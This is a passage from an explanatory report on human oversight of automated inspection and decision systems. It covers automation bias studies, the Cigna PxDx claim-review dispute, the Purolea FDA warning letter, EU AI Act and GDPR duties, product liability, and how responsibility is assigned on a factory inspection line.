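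| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the table does not show how they would have rated the same images without a suggestion, so we can't attribute the whole gap to automation bias. Correct suggestions may also have raised the scores in the first column. A real system that was wrong on 30% of images would probably not stay in use for long.

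A later experiment on brain scans avoids the first of these problems, because the same people read each scan with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw its false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

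In both studies, inexperienced people were the most easily misled. The results differ on whether long experience protects people completely, but nine readers are too few to settle this. A factory that has its newest employee check the machine's decisions because the work looks easy is probably choosing the wrong person.

### How to recognise a review that exists only on paper

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of how the American health insurer Cigna reviewed claims. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna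 doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Cigna disputes this account. In a press release, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx is software that matches codes and involves no AI or algorithm. In a longer reply, it said that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients have received them, and automatically pays 94% of the claims involved. It also said that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code.

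Part of this reply is irrelevant to judging the human check. Software can cause automation bias without using AI, and the 94% are claims that no doctor had to review. The relevant dispute is over how doctors handled the rest. Cigna called it "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

No court has settled the dispute. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs' insurance claims had never gone through PxDx. But the judge let other legal claims about the use of PxDx go forward, as Courthouse News reported. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027.

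Three kinds of records can help show whether a review is only nominal, and the first is the time spent on each case. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours in total. If review times weren't logged, the number of cases can be enough. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, according to ProPublica. If she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim, which is hardly enough to open a patient's file.

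Short review times are good evidence that a review failed, but long ones don't show that it worked. The students who checked after the robot took as long as those working alone and still found fewer defects. People can also leave a case open while they do something else. It helps to record whether the reviewer opened the source she was supposed to compare with the machine's answer, such as the patient's file or the unmarked image.

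The override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the machine's answer. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's institutions, cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The auditors found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases, which is an override rate of 5%. According to the EDPS, this may reflect justified trust, but it also raises the question of how independently the officers judged.

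An organisation has to check a sample of a reviewer's overrides, because the override rate alone doesn't show whether they were right. Suppose a machine gives 1,000 verdicts and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who overrides exactly those 50 and one who overrides 50 at random both have an override rate of 5%, but the second corrects only two or three errors and introduces 47 or 48 new ones. An override rate of zero is easier to interpret. If earlier tests showed that the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, 500 cases should contain about ten errors, and a reviewer who overrode nothing probably missed them all.

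The number of errors caught is the most direct evidence, but only if the organisation also knows how many there were to catch. It can plant a known number of errors, but it can't rely on complaints to provide the total. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If people who were wrongly denied appealed at the same rate, appeals would miss 950 of every 1,000 wrong denials. One man who did appeal waited seven months before an independent reviewer found that his vitamin D test had been necessary.

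### Let people judge before they see the machine's answer

If the reviewer records her own verdict first, the machine can't influence it. The students who inspected the circuit boards alone were in nearly this position, since they saw no marks, and they found more of the difficult defects. The "safety net" in German breast screening also appeared only after the radiologist had made her own judgement.

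People who judge a case first may still defer to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiologists in training reassessed mammograms with an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. An organisation should therefore keep both the first and the final verdict. If reviewers often change a correct verdict to a wrong one, the final discussion of the case needs as much attention as the first look.

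This measure takes time because the reviewer has to examine each case fully. It also doesn't work by itself when she sees only the items the machine rejected, since she then knows the machine's result as soon as an item arrives. On the inspection line, a machine that misses 20% of defects and wrongly rejects 2% of sound items would send her 1,195 items a month. The factory could hide the machine's result by mixing in 1,200 items that it had passed, but only one or two of those would have real defects, so they would reveal little about what the machine misses.

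### Plant errors and tell people how they did

The fake threats that airports insert into X-ray images, a technique called threat image projection, also give screeners feedback. According to EDPS, the threats appear at unpredictable moments, and the screener immediately learns whether she found or missed each one. This gives her a reason to keep looking and gives the airport a record of her performance. EDPS recommends similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions, but it gives no figures for how much they improve detection.

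Suppose an inspector examines every item the machine has passed. The items she sees now contain about one defect in 980, compared with one in 200 before the machine arrived. Planting about 200 defects a month would bring the rate back to roughly one in 200. If she missed 60 of the planted defects, the factory would also know that her miss rate was probably between 24% and 36%.

The planted defects have to resemble those the machine misses. If it misses faint scratches and the factory plants obvious dents, the inspector will score well, but the scratches will still get through undetected. The factory should also count her false alarms, because someone who expects more defects may reject more good items.

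New inspectors should see the machine fail during training. EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. The students in the circuit board study, by contrast, watched the robot get everything right for three quarters of the session before it missed anything.

Of these measures, individual feedback probably has the strongest experimental support. In Cymek's experiment, people working in pairs stopped loafing merely because they expected to hear about their own performance afterwards. Such feedback costs little, but the organisation must record each person's verdicts separately, which is impossible when a batch of 50 approvals goes through under one signature. The experiment covered only one session, so it does not show whether the effect lasts for years or what happens if the feedback turns out to be a formality.

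People may also want to know whether their corrections made any difference. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see what their comments changed. A filter that let them choose conversations made the work more interesting, and they valued a feature for sharing cases with colleagues, but neither removed their doubt that their interventions mattered. A factory can more easily show inspectors the effect of their corrections. If an inspector's note about missed cracks leads the supplier to retrain the machine, the factory can tell her so.

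### Limit the caseload

A reviewer needs enough time to make an independent comparison. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

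Pressure to work faster can also make a careful reviewer look like a poor employee. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that her managers cared more about speed than accuracy. In one case, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient instead of the baby, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Cigna assigned each task a "handle time", according to PNHP, a doctors' organisation that reposted the article. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Day and others said it was the most they were supposed to take.

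The daily limit on cases per reviewer should depend on how long a careful review takes. If a review takes four minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, she can review 90 cases. If the machine sends her 300, the organisation can hire more people, use triage to send her fewer cases, or openly accept that nobody reviews the other 210. If it expects her to finish all 300, each gets 72 seconds. The organisation can find out how long a careful review takes by planting errors in cases, giving reviewers different time limits, and seeing at which limit they start to miss more of the errors.

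There is little evidence for any particular caseload limit. EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias, but this does not establish a safe number of casings per hour. A fixed minimum time per case is a poor substitute for a caseload limit, because a reviewer can wait for the timer to run out without looking.

### Give people the power to stop the process

A reviewer who finds an error has to be able to act on it. In Poland, an algorithm used by employment offices until 2019 sorted jobseekers into groups that received different kinds of help. The rules allowed advisers to override it, but EDPS reports that they had too many cases and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

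If approving an item takes one click and rejecting it requires a three-minute form, a reviewer with a long queue has a reason to approve. The factory could ask her to briefly explain a random sample of her approvals, so that agreeing with the machine sometimes takes effort too. It should let her stop the line without asking a supervisor, and should not punish her for an honest mistake. A supervisor can still decide when to restart the line.

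Formal power may not be enough if people know which answer their employer wants. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first. On the inspection line, a manager who pays a bonus for output and complains about every stoppage encourages the inspector to let doubtful items through.

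The evidence is mixed on whether explanations, such as the machine's reason for passing an item, help reviewers find errors, as many organisations hope. EDPS reports that in a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations made the choices less accurate. Other research found that simple explanations reduced overreliance when the task was difficult. An explanation is most useful if the reviewer can check it against something else. If the machine marks the scratch it found, she can look at it herself, whereas a fluent paragraph may only make her more confident.

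### Four conditions to use as a checklist

Sterz and colleagues, whose work EDPS and other researchers draw on, hold that a person can oversee a machine effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. As Faas, Kerstan and colleagues explain them, causal power means she can intervene to reduce the risk. Epistemic access means she knows enough to recognise the risk and deal with it. Self-control means she is in charge of her actions and not, for instance, exhausted or drunk. Fitting intentions means she is motivated to do the job properly.

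The table applies these conditions to the inspection line.

| Condition | What the inspector needs | How the factory can check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to reject an item and stop the line | Ask her to stop the line during a drill | A supervisor must agree first |
| Epistemic access | A clear view of the item and knowledge of what the machine tends to miss | Plant defects of the kinds it misses | She sees only the word "passed" |
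| Self-control | Rest, few interruptions and enough time | Compare detection early and late in the shift | Her miss rate rises after the second hour |
| Fitting intentions | Goals that reward finding defects | Read the bonus rules and ask how managers react to stoppages | Her pay depends only on output |

The conditions are useful because strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. An inspector with excellent eyesight and plenty of time still can't prevent a shipment if she isn't allowed to stop it. The conditions also help people examine what the employer controls before blaming the inspector for an error she had little chance of preventing.

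However, a factory could meet all four conditions and still have a poor check. The students who worked after the robot could mark any defect, had training and reference pictures, took breaks and said they felt responsible, yet they apparently missed more than twice as many of the difficult defects as students working alone. One could argue that their attention had lapsed, so they lacked self-control in the relevant sense, but this showed only in the five planted misses, not in what the students said or in the researchers' measurements of time and area.

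### Whether requiring human oversight can make things worse

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, raises a more fundamental objection in a 2022 paper on government algorithms. He argues that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies demand of them. Requiring a human check can therefore legitimise a flawed system, because officials and the public believe that the person checking will catch its errors. The agency then has less reason to fix the algorithm or to ask whether it should use one. Green proposes that agencies justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt either.

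The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that relying on people as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and says that organisations should reject some systems outright. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on doctors to catch such errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system. The draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing carry a similar risk where they let a manufacturer test a model less because a person reviews its output.

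Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, defend human oversight but agree that it creates an illusion of control when it is poorly designed. They think it can work if the organisation assigns it deliberately, gives people the means to do it and judges it by how far it reduces harm. They would also spread it over several layers. For example, a radiologist corrects individual reports while someone else looks for patterns across many cases. Some of the best evidence that oversight can work comes from breast screening, where large studies counted the cancers that radiologists found when working with AI. Cymek's experiment with individual feedback also suggests that at least some failures of attention have a remedy.

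The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an organisation may assume before it has evidence. Green's objection is strongest where nobody can readily say which answers are wrong, as when an official decides how much help an unemployed person deserves. An agency can't easily plant errors in such decisions or calculate a miss rate. A factory has little excuse for relying on an inspector whose performance it has never measured, because it can do both.

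When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS proposes treating the system as if it worked alone, which is a sensible default. On the inspection line, the machine alone lets 50 defects through each month. If the factory wants no more defects to escape than the 23 that got past the two human inspectors, the person after the machine has to find at least 27 of those 50, so she can miss at most 46% of them. A miss rate of 30% would meet that limit, but if working after the machine raises her rate to 60%, too many defects will escape. Until the factory has measured her miss rate on these defects, it should assume that all 50 escape.

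## Assigning responsibility when a machine does the checking

If two inspectors pass a cracked casing and it gives a customer an electric shock, the factory can look up who they were. Both had the casing in front of them and could have rejected it. If a machine has replaced the second inspector, only one person looked at the casing, but several others affected whether it passed. An engineer chose the rejection threshold, a manager accepted the test results, and somebody decided that one inspector was enough.

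### Responsibility for an item and for the system

A person who examines an item and gives a verdict that counts is responsible for that item. Automation moves people from this role to deciding how items are checked, which makes them responsible for the system. A failure looks different under each kind of responsibility.

The second inspector failed whenever she passed a crack that she should have seen. A manager who approves a machine with a 20% miss rate has accepted that it will miss about 50 of the 250 defects a month. A machine that misses that many is working as approved, so one escaped defect is not evidence that the manager did anything wrong. To judge the manager, the factory has to ask whether 20% was acceptable for that kind of defect, whether the test behind the figure was sound, and whether the manager would have noticed if the figure had changed.

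Mistakes by the person who sets the threshold spread further than the inspector's, since a badly chosen threshold affects every item on the line. But she can spend two weeks thinking about the choice, while the inspector has seconds for each casing.

The manager can be accountable for the machine in more than name only if she knows its miss rate for each type of defect, what the test did not cover, and what has changed since the test. Suppose the supplier installs an update on Friday evening and she hears about it on Monday morning. If the line runs all weekend, about 4,000 items will have gone through a version that nobody at the factory tested.

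She must also be able to act on what she knows by refusing an update, holding back a batch or bringing back the second inspector. If she can only email her concerns to the plant director, the director is the accountable person, whatever the organisation chart shows.

The first inspector is still responsible for his own verdicts, but not for the machine's, which he usually can't see or influence. People in some roles, such as the Qualified Person who certifies medicines in the EU, also remain legally responsible for particular batches.

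### The Purolea case

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. Federal investigators inspected its plant in October 2025. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, the company told them that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production records (the instructions for making each product).

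The investigators found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation (documented evidence that its manufacturing process worked as intended). The company replied that it had not known about this requirement because the AI agent "never told" it.

The FDA treated the failure to review the AI's documents as a violation of section 211.22(c) of the federal code. That section, *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR), makes a drug manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects the identity, strength, quality or purity of the drug. The unit has to read each draft and decide whether to approve it, whether an employee, a consultant or an AI agent wrote it, so using AI did not excuse the failure.

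The agency takes the same view of outside contractors. The letter tells the owner she is responsible for the quality of her drugs regardless of any agreement with a contract facility. If a company can't transfer that responsibility to a contractor, which can be sued, it can hardly transfer it to software.

If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. This review would catch a wrong limit in a specification. It might not have caught the missing validation, because there was no faulty document to reject. The reviewer would have had to compare the AI's procedures with the regulations to notice the gap. A reviewer who learned the rules from the same AI agent would probably have missed it. The FDA also told the company that it should hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which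 seems the better remedy for an omission.

Manufacturing Chemist, a trade magazine, reports that this is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing deficiency. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), an attorney says the action does not mean the agency opposes AI. Quality Digest argues that the AI problems were only a consequence of more basic ones. Investigators had found insects and filth in the plant, and the company had not tested its finished products for microbes or properly tested its ingredients.

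Purolea's quality unit had not even made sure that anyone reviewed the batch records before release, so procedures written by people would probably have fared no better. We can therefore learn little from the case about a competent unit that reads an AI-written specification carefully and still misses an error. Section 211.22(c) makes that unit responsible for its approval too, but the FDA might well treat the error as an ordinary mistake to investigate and correct.

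### What the EU AI Act asks of suppliers and users

The AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 is mostly about the provider, who must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As the text published by the European Commission sets out, the people who oversee the system must be able, as appropriate, to:

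- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

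This division leaves responsibility unclear where the provider's and deployer's decisions interact. Suppose a reviewer approves a wrong output out of habit. The provider warned her about automation bias, but also displayed the machine's verdict in large green letters before she had looked at the case. The deployer trained her and gave her authority to override the machine, but sent her 300 cases a day. Each can blame the other with some justification. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, because people who know about it can still have it. A buyer should therefore settle in the contract who will measure how many errors get past the reviewer and the machine together, and who must change what if the number is too high.

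None of these duties applies yet. Under changes the European Union made in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. Machinery will get its own rules, due to apply by the same date.

Companies also have few official standards to work from. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements, but no company can yet get that benefit for human oversight.

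A camera on the inspection line that only looks for scratches is not a high-risk system. But under the amended Act, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, even if the factory calls its work quality control. A camera that looks for cracks that could cause an electric shock might be one. That alone doesn't make it high-risk, because the Act sets further conditions about the product the component belongs to, and a camera beside the line is not obviously part of the casing it inspects. The factory should settle this before it buys the system.

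A deployer can also become a provider without intending to. Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating workers, so if the factory started using its scratch camera to rate the inspectors' performance, it could become responsible for the design of a system it bought.

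### When a person's involvement is enough under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

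Under EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each automated decision as a "token gesture". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

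The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its method only in broad terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

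In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The loan applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

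Adding a person at the end therefore doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22, which applies according to how far the earlier score determines the result. The judgment sets no percentage, and frequent agreement doesn't prove that bank employees follow the score blindly. A bank could check by giving them test files with wrong scores. If they refuse sound applicants whose only flaw is a false low score, the score is determining the result.

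The law leaves some uncertainty about how much human involvement is enough. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined meaningful intervention. Under the British regulator's test, in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, so a right to complain afterwards would not be enough. The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 as part of a wider reform, but the member states' first draft compromise left out that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

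Article 22 covers decisions about people, so it does not affect whether a machine may reject a casing, but it can apply to decisions about the inspectors. The planted defects used to measure how well the check works also produce a miss rate for each inspector. If software used these rates to cut an inspector's pay or select her for dismissal, with a manager only clicking "confirm", the factory would be in much the same position as the bank. The manager should look at which defects the inspector missed and under what conditions, and hear her explanation, before deciding.

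### Who pays for an injury

Under product liability law, a person injured by a defective product does not need to prove that anyone was careless. The EU has had such a rule since 1985. A new version, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates under their control or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

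The factory is liable as the manufacturer for a cracked casing, whether a person or a machine missed the crack. Good test results for the machine are no defence to a claim that the casing was unsafe. It is less clear whether the customer could also claim against the camera's supplier, because the camera is not part of the casing. The factory's best way to recover money from the supplier is probably through their contract, so it should agree with the supplier in advance who would bear the cost of a missed defect.

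The new directive makes records more important. If the injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Records can also help the factory. Unlike a human inspector's initials, a photograph taken by the machine just before shipping might show that the casing was intact and that the crack came later.

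People can bring claims up to ten years after the sale, or up to 25 years in some cases of slowly developing injury. A factory that deleted its inspection images after the AI Act's six-month minimum would have little evidence to show the court. The factory should keep records that matter for safety much longer, but delete data about individual inspectors once it no longer needs that data.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes liable for it as a manufacturer. Retraining a purchased AI system might count as such a modification. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, but not the production the factory loses when the camera wrongly rejects good casings.

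### The moral crumple zone

Even if the law makes the company pay, it may not settle whom people will blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator instead protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

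One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control room light made it look closed, because the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made it worse. Elish argues that blaming their error hid how the control room's design had contributed to it.

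An even closer parallel to the second check is a 2018 death in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car hit a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The operator, whose job was to watch and intervene, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact but had not recognised her as a pedestrian. The board also criticised how Uber supervised its operators. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

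The operator was partly to blame, since nothing forced her to look at the phone. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert for hours beside a machine that usually needed no help, and research had long suggested that people do this badly. The idea of a moral crumple zone is most useful if it leads investigators to examine both the operator's conduct and the company's decisions, without giving every operator an excuse.

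Experiments suggest that outsiders blame people more readily than machines in some situations. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about fatal crashes in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both had, they blamed the machine less. The second case resembles the usual position of a reviewer, who comes under scrutiny when the machine was wrong and she failed to correct it.

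In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had people act as jurors in a case about a missed brain bleed. When an AI system had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, about 73% sided with the patient. When the AI had missed it too, 50% did, which was not clearly different from the 56% when there was no AI. The participants read short written cases, whereas a real jury would hear experts and argue about the evidence.

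If real juries react the same way, they give reviewers a reason to accept every flag. In the Stockholm screening study, radiologists rightly dismissed most of the cases that only the AI had flagged. A radiologist who expects a lawsuit over each mistaken dismissal may recall those women instead, and many healthy women would have unnecessary tests. An organisation should therefore record how often the machine's flags turn out to be false, so that anyone judging a dismissal later can see how reasonable it was.

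Douer and Meyer (2021), in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had participants classify items with the help of systems of varying quality and measured how responsible they felt. This was strongly related to how much they could contribute beyond what the system did. Their sense of responsibility was therefore fairly accurate, but it means an employer can't assume that a reviewer who adds little will feel fully responsible for the result. The study of students inspecting circuit boards also suggested that feeling responsible doesn't guarantee good work.

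The inspection line shows why blame for single items can be unfair. Suppose an inspector's miss rate doubles when she works after the machine, so that 30 defects escape each month instead of 15. The arrangement causes the additional 15, but nobody can tell which of the 30 they are. If the factory disciplines her for each escaped defect, about half the time it punishes her for a miss caused by its own decision to have her work after the machine.

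### Whether someone must sign

People often argue that a named person must sign for the check. Otherwise, they say, each person assumes that someone else is taking care, and an injured customer has no person to turn to. Cymek's experiment with simulated plant monitoring partly supports this argument. Participants stopped loafing when they expected individual feedback, so personal accountability can improve a check.

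But those people expected to learn how well they had performed, which a signature does not measure. FDA's *Cosmobeauti Laboratories Manufacturing Inc* (2023), another warning letter, describes a sunscreen manufacturer whose quality unit included the owner and a regulatory consultant. The consultant told investigators that both of them had backdated review steps in the batch records. The records made it look as if the company had reviewed the production steps on time, but the entries were evidence only that somebody had filled them in later.

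The reply also confuses two reasons for naming someone responsible. One is that somebody should compensate the customer. The company can do this even if it wasn't careless, since it chose the arrangement, profits from it and can buy insurance. The other is that somebody deserves blame, which is true only of a person who could reasonably have acted differently. Having an inspector sign doesn't help the customer get compensated, and it makes her an easy target for blame that may belong to someone else.

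A signature is fair when the signer could realistically find out whether the statement was true and could refuse to sign without being punished. The statement should also be no broader than what the signer checked. An inspector with good light and enough time can fairly sign "I examined this casing and saw no crack", but not "This casing is free of defects", because nobody can know that from looking. A shift supervisor who never sees the casings could sign "the machine ran with the approved settings from 06:00 to 14:00", provided she can read the settings log.

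The same goes for managers. A quality manager who signs that the machine is fit for use needs the test results for each type of defect and the authority to reject the machine. If the plant director has already ordered it, dismissed the second inspectors and promised the savings to head office, her signature has little effect on the decision, and the director should sign instead.

### A responsibility table for the inspection line

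Suppose the factory keeps the first inspector, replaces the second with the machine, and has a senior inspector settle any disagreement between inspector and machine. The following table lists who would make each of the main decisions. A smaller factory could combine some of the roles, but the auditor should not also set or approve the threshold.

| Decision | Who makes it | What that person needs | Limit |
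|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or reject a casing | First inspector | Good light, enough time, and no view of the machine's verdict | Answers only for his own verdict |
| Set or change the threshold | Process engineer proposes, quality manager approves | Miss and false alarm rates at the old and new settings, for each type of defect | Neither can make the change alone |
| Approve the test | Quality manager | The test plan, the results and the figures for the two human inspectors | Must not have trained the machine |
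| Settle disagreements | Senior inspector | The casing itself and about 70 hours a month | The auditor re-examines a sample of her decisions |
| Audit the arrangement | Auditor from outside production | Planted defects and complete logs | Can read the logs but not change them or the settings |
| Stop the machine | Anyone on the line | A stop button and protection from punishment for an honest mistake | Can't restart it alone |
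| Restart the machine | Quality manager | The cause of the stop and evidence that it is fixed | Must record her reasons |
| Accept the remaining risk | Plant director | The audit results and a budget to act on them | Can't pass this to the supplier or the inspectors |

The 70 hours come from the number of disagreements. If the machine misses 20% of defects, the inspector misses 30%, each wrongly rejects 2% of sound items, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 95 defective and 1,950 sound casings a month. At two minutes each, that is about 68 hours. If the senior inspector has only 20 hours to spare, she gets about 35 seconds per casing, which is too little time for the decisions the factory has made her responsible for.

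Somebody should also monitor whether she still judges for herself. Guidance from the financial centre Abu Dhabi Global Market recommends tracking how often reviewers accept an AI system's output and why, and flagging reviewers who routinely agree. The guidance concerns decisions about people, but the auditor could do the same for disputed casings.

To see how the table works, suppose a customer gets a shock from a cracked casing in March. According to the log, the machine gave the casing a defect score of 0.55 and passed it, and the first inspector passed it too. In February the engineer had proposed raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 to reduce false alarms, and the quality manager had approved the change after seeing new test results for scratches but not for cracks.

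The company compensates the customer. The quality manager is responsible for approving the change without test results for cracks, and the engineer for proposing it without them. If the plant director refused to pay for more test casings, much of the blame is his. The first inspector is at fault only if he should have seen the crack in the time he had. To judge this, the factory can put the casing, or one with a similar crack, back on the line among ordinary items and see how many of his colleagues find it.

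## Auditing the automated checker in use and restoring the human check

In the example of the cracked casing, the factory loosened the machine's threshold in February and didn't learn that cracks were getting through until a customer got a shock in March. To find out sooner, it has to keep measuring the machine's performance after launch, because the acceptance test covered only the model, casings and lighting in use at the time. It also needs people who can take over the second check again.

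### What can change after launch

The items being inspected may change. If a new supplier's plastic is glossier, reflections may hide faint scratches and the machine will reject fewer casings, which will look like better quality in the monthly figures.

The equipment may change slowly, as a lamp ages or dust collects on the lens, or suddenly, when somebody installs new camera software. A slow loss of light shows up as a drop in the average brightness of the photographs, possibly before it affects any verdicts.

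When the supplier updates the model, every score can shift at once. If the old threshold is too low for the new version, everybody notices because rejections jump, but nobody complains if it is too high, because rejections fall.

The first inspector may also look less carefully once he trusts the machine to catch what he misses. If his miss rate rises from 30% to 45% while the machine's stays at 20%, and their errors are independent, the number of defects that get past both rises from 15 to 22 or 23 a month. The machine's own miss rate would stay the same, so the factory has to measure their combined miss rate.

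Draft Annex 22, from PIC/S and the EU's medicines inspectors, covers these changes in four clauses. Under clause 10.1, the manufacturer must put the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before launch. It must document any later change, decide whether to retest the model, and fully justify a decision not to. This also applies to the glossier plastic, because the clause includes physical objects that the model uses as input. If the factory replaces a lamp with an identical one, it could probably justify a short check instead of a full retest.

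Clause 10.2 requires configuration control, including effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. Clause 10.3 requires regular monitoring of the model's performance, for example to detect deteriorating or changed lighting. Clause 10.4 requires the manufacturer to check regularly whether the inputs are still within the range the model was meant for, and to define metrics for drift.

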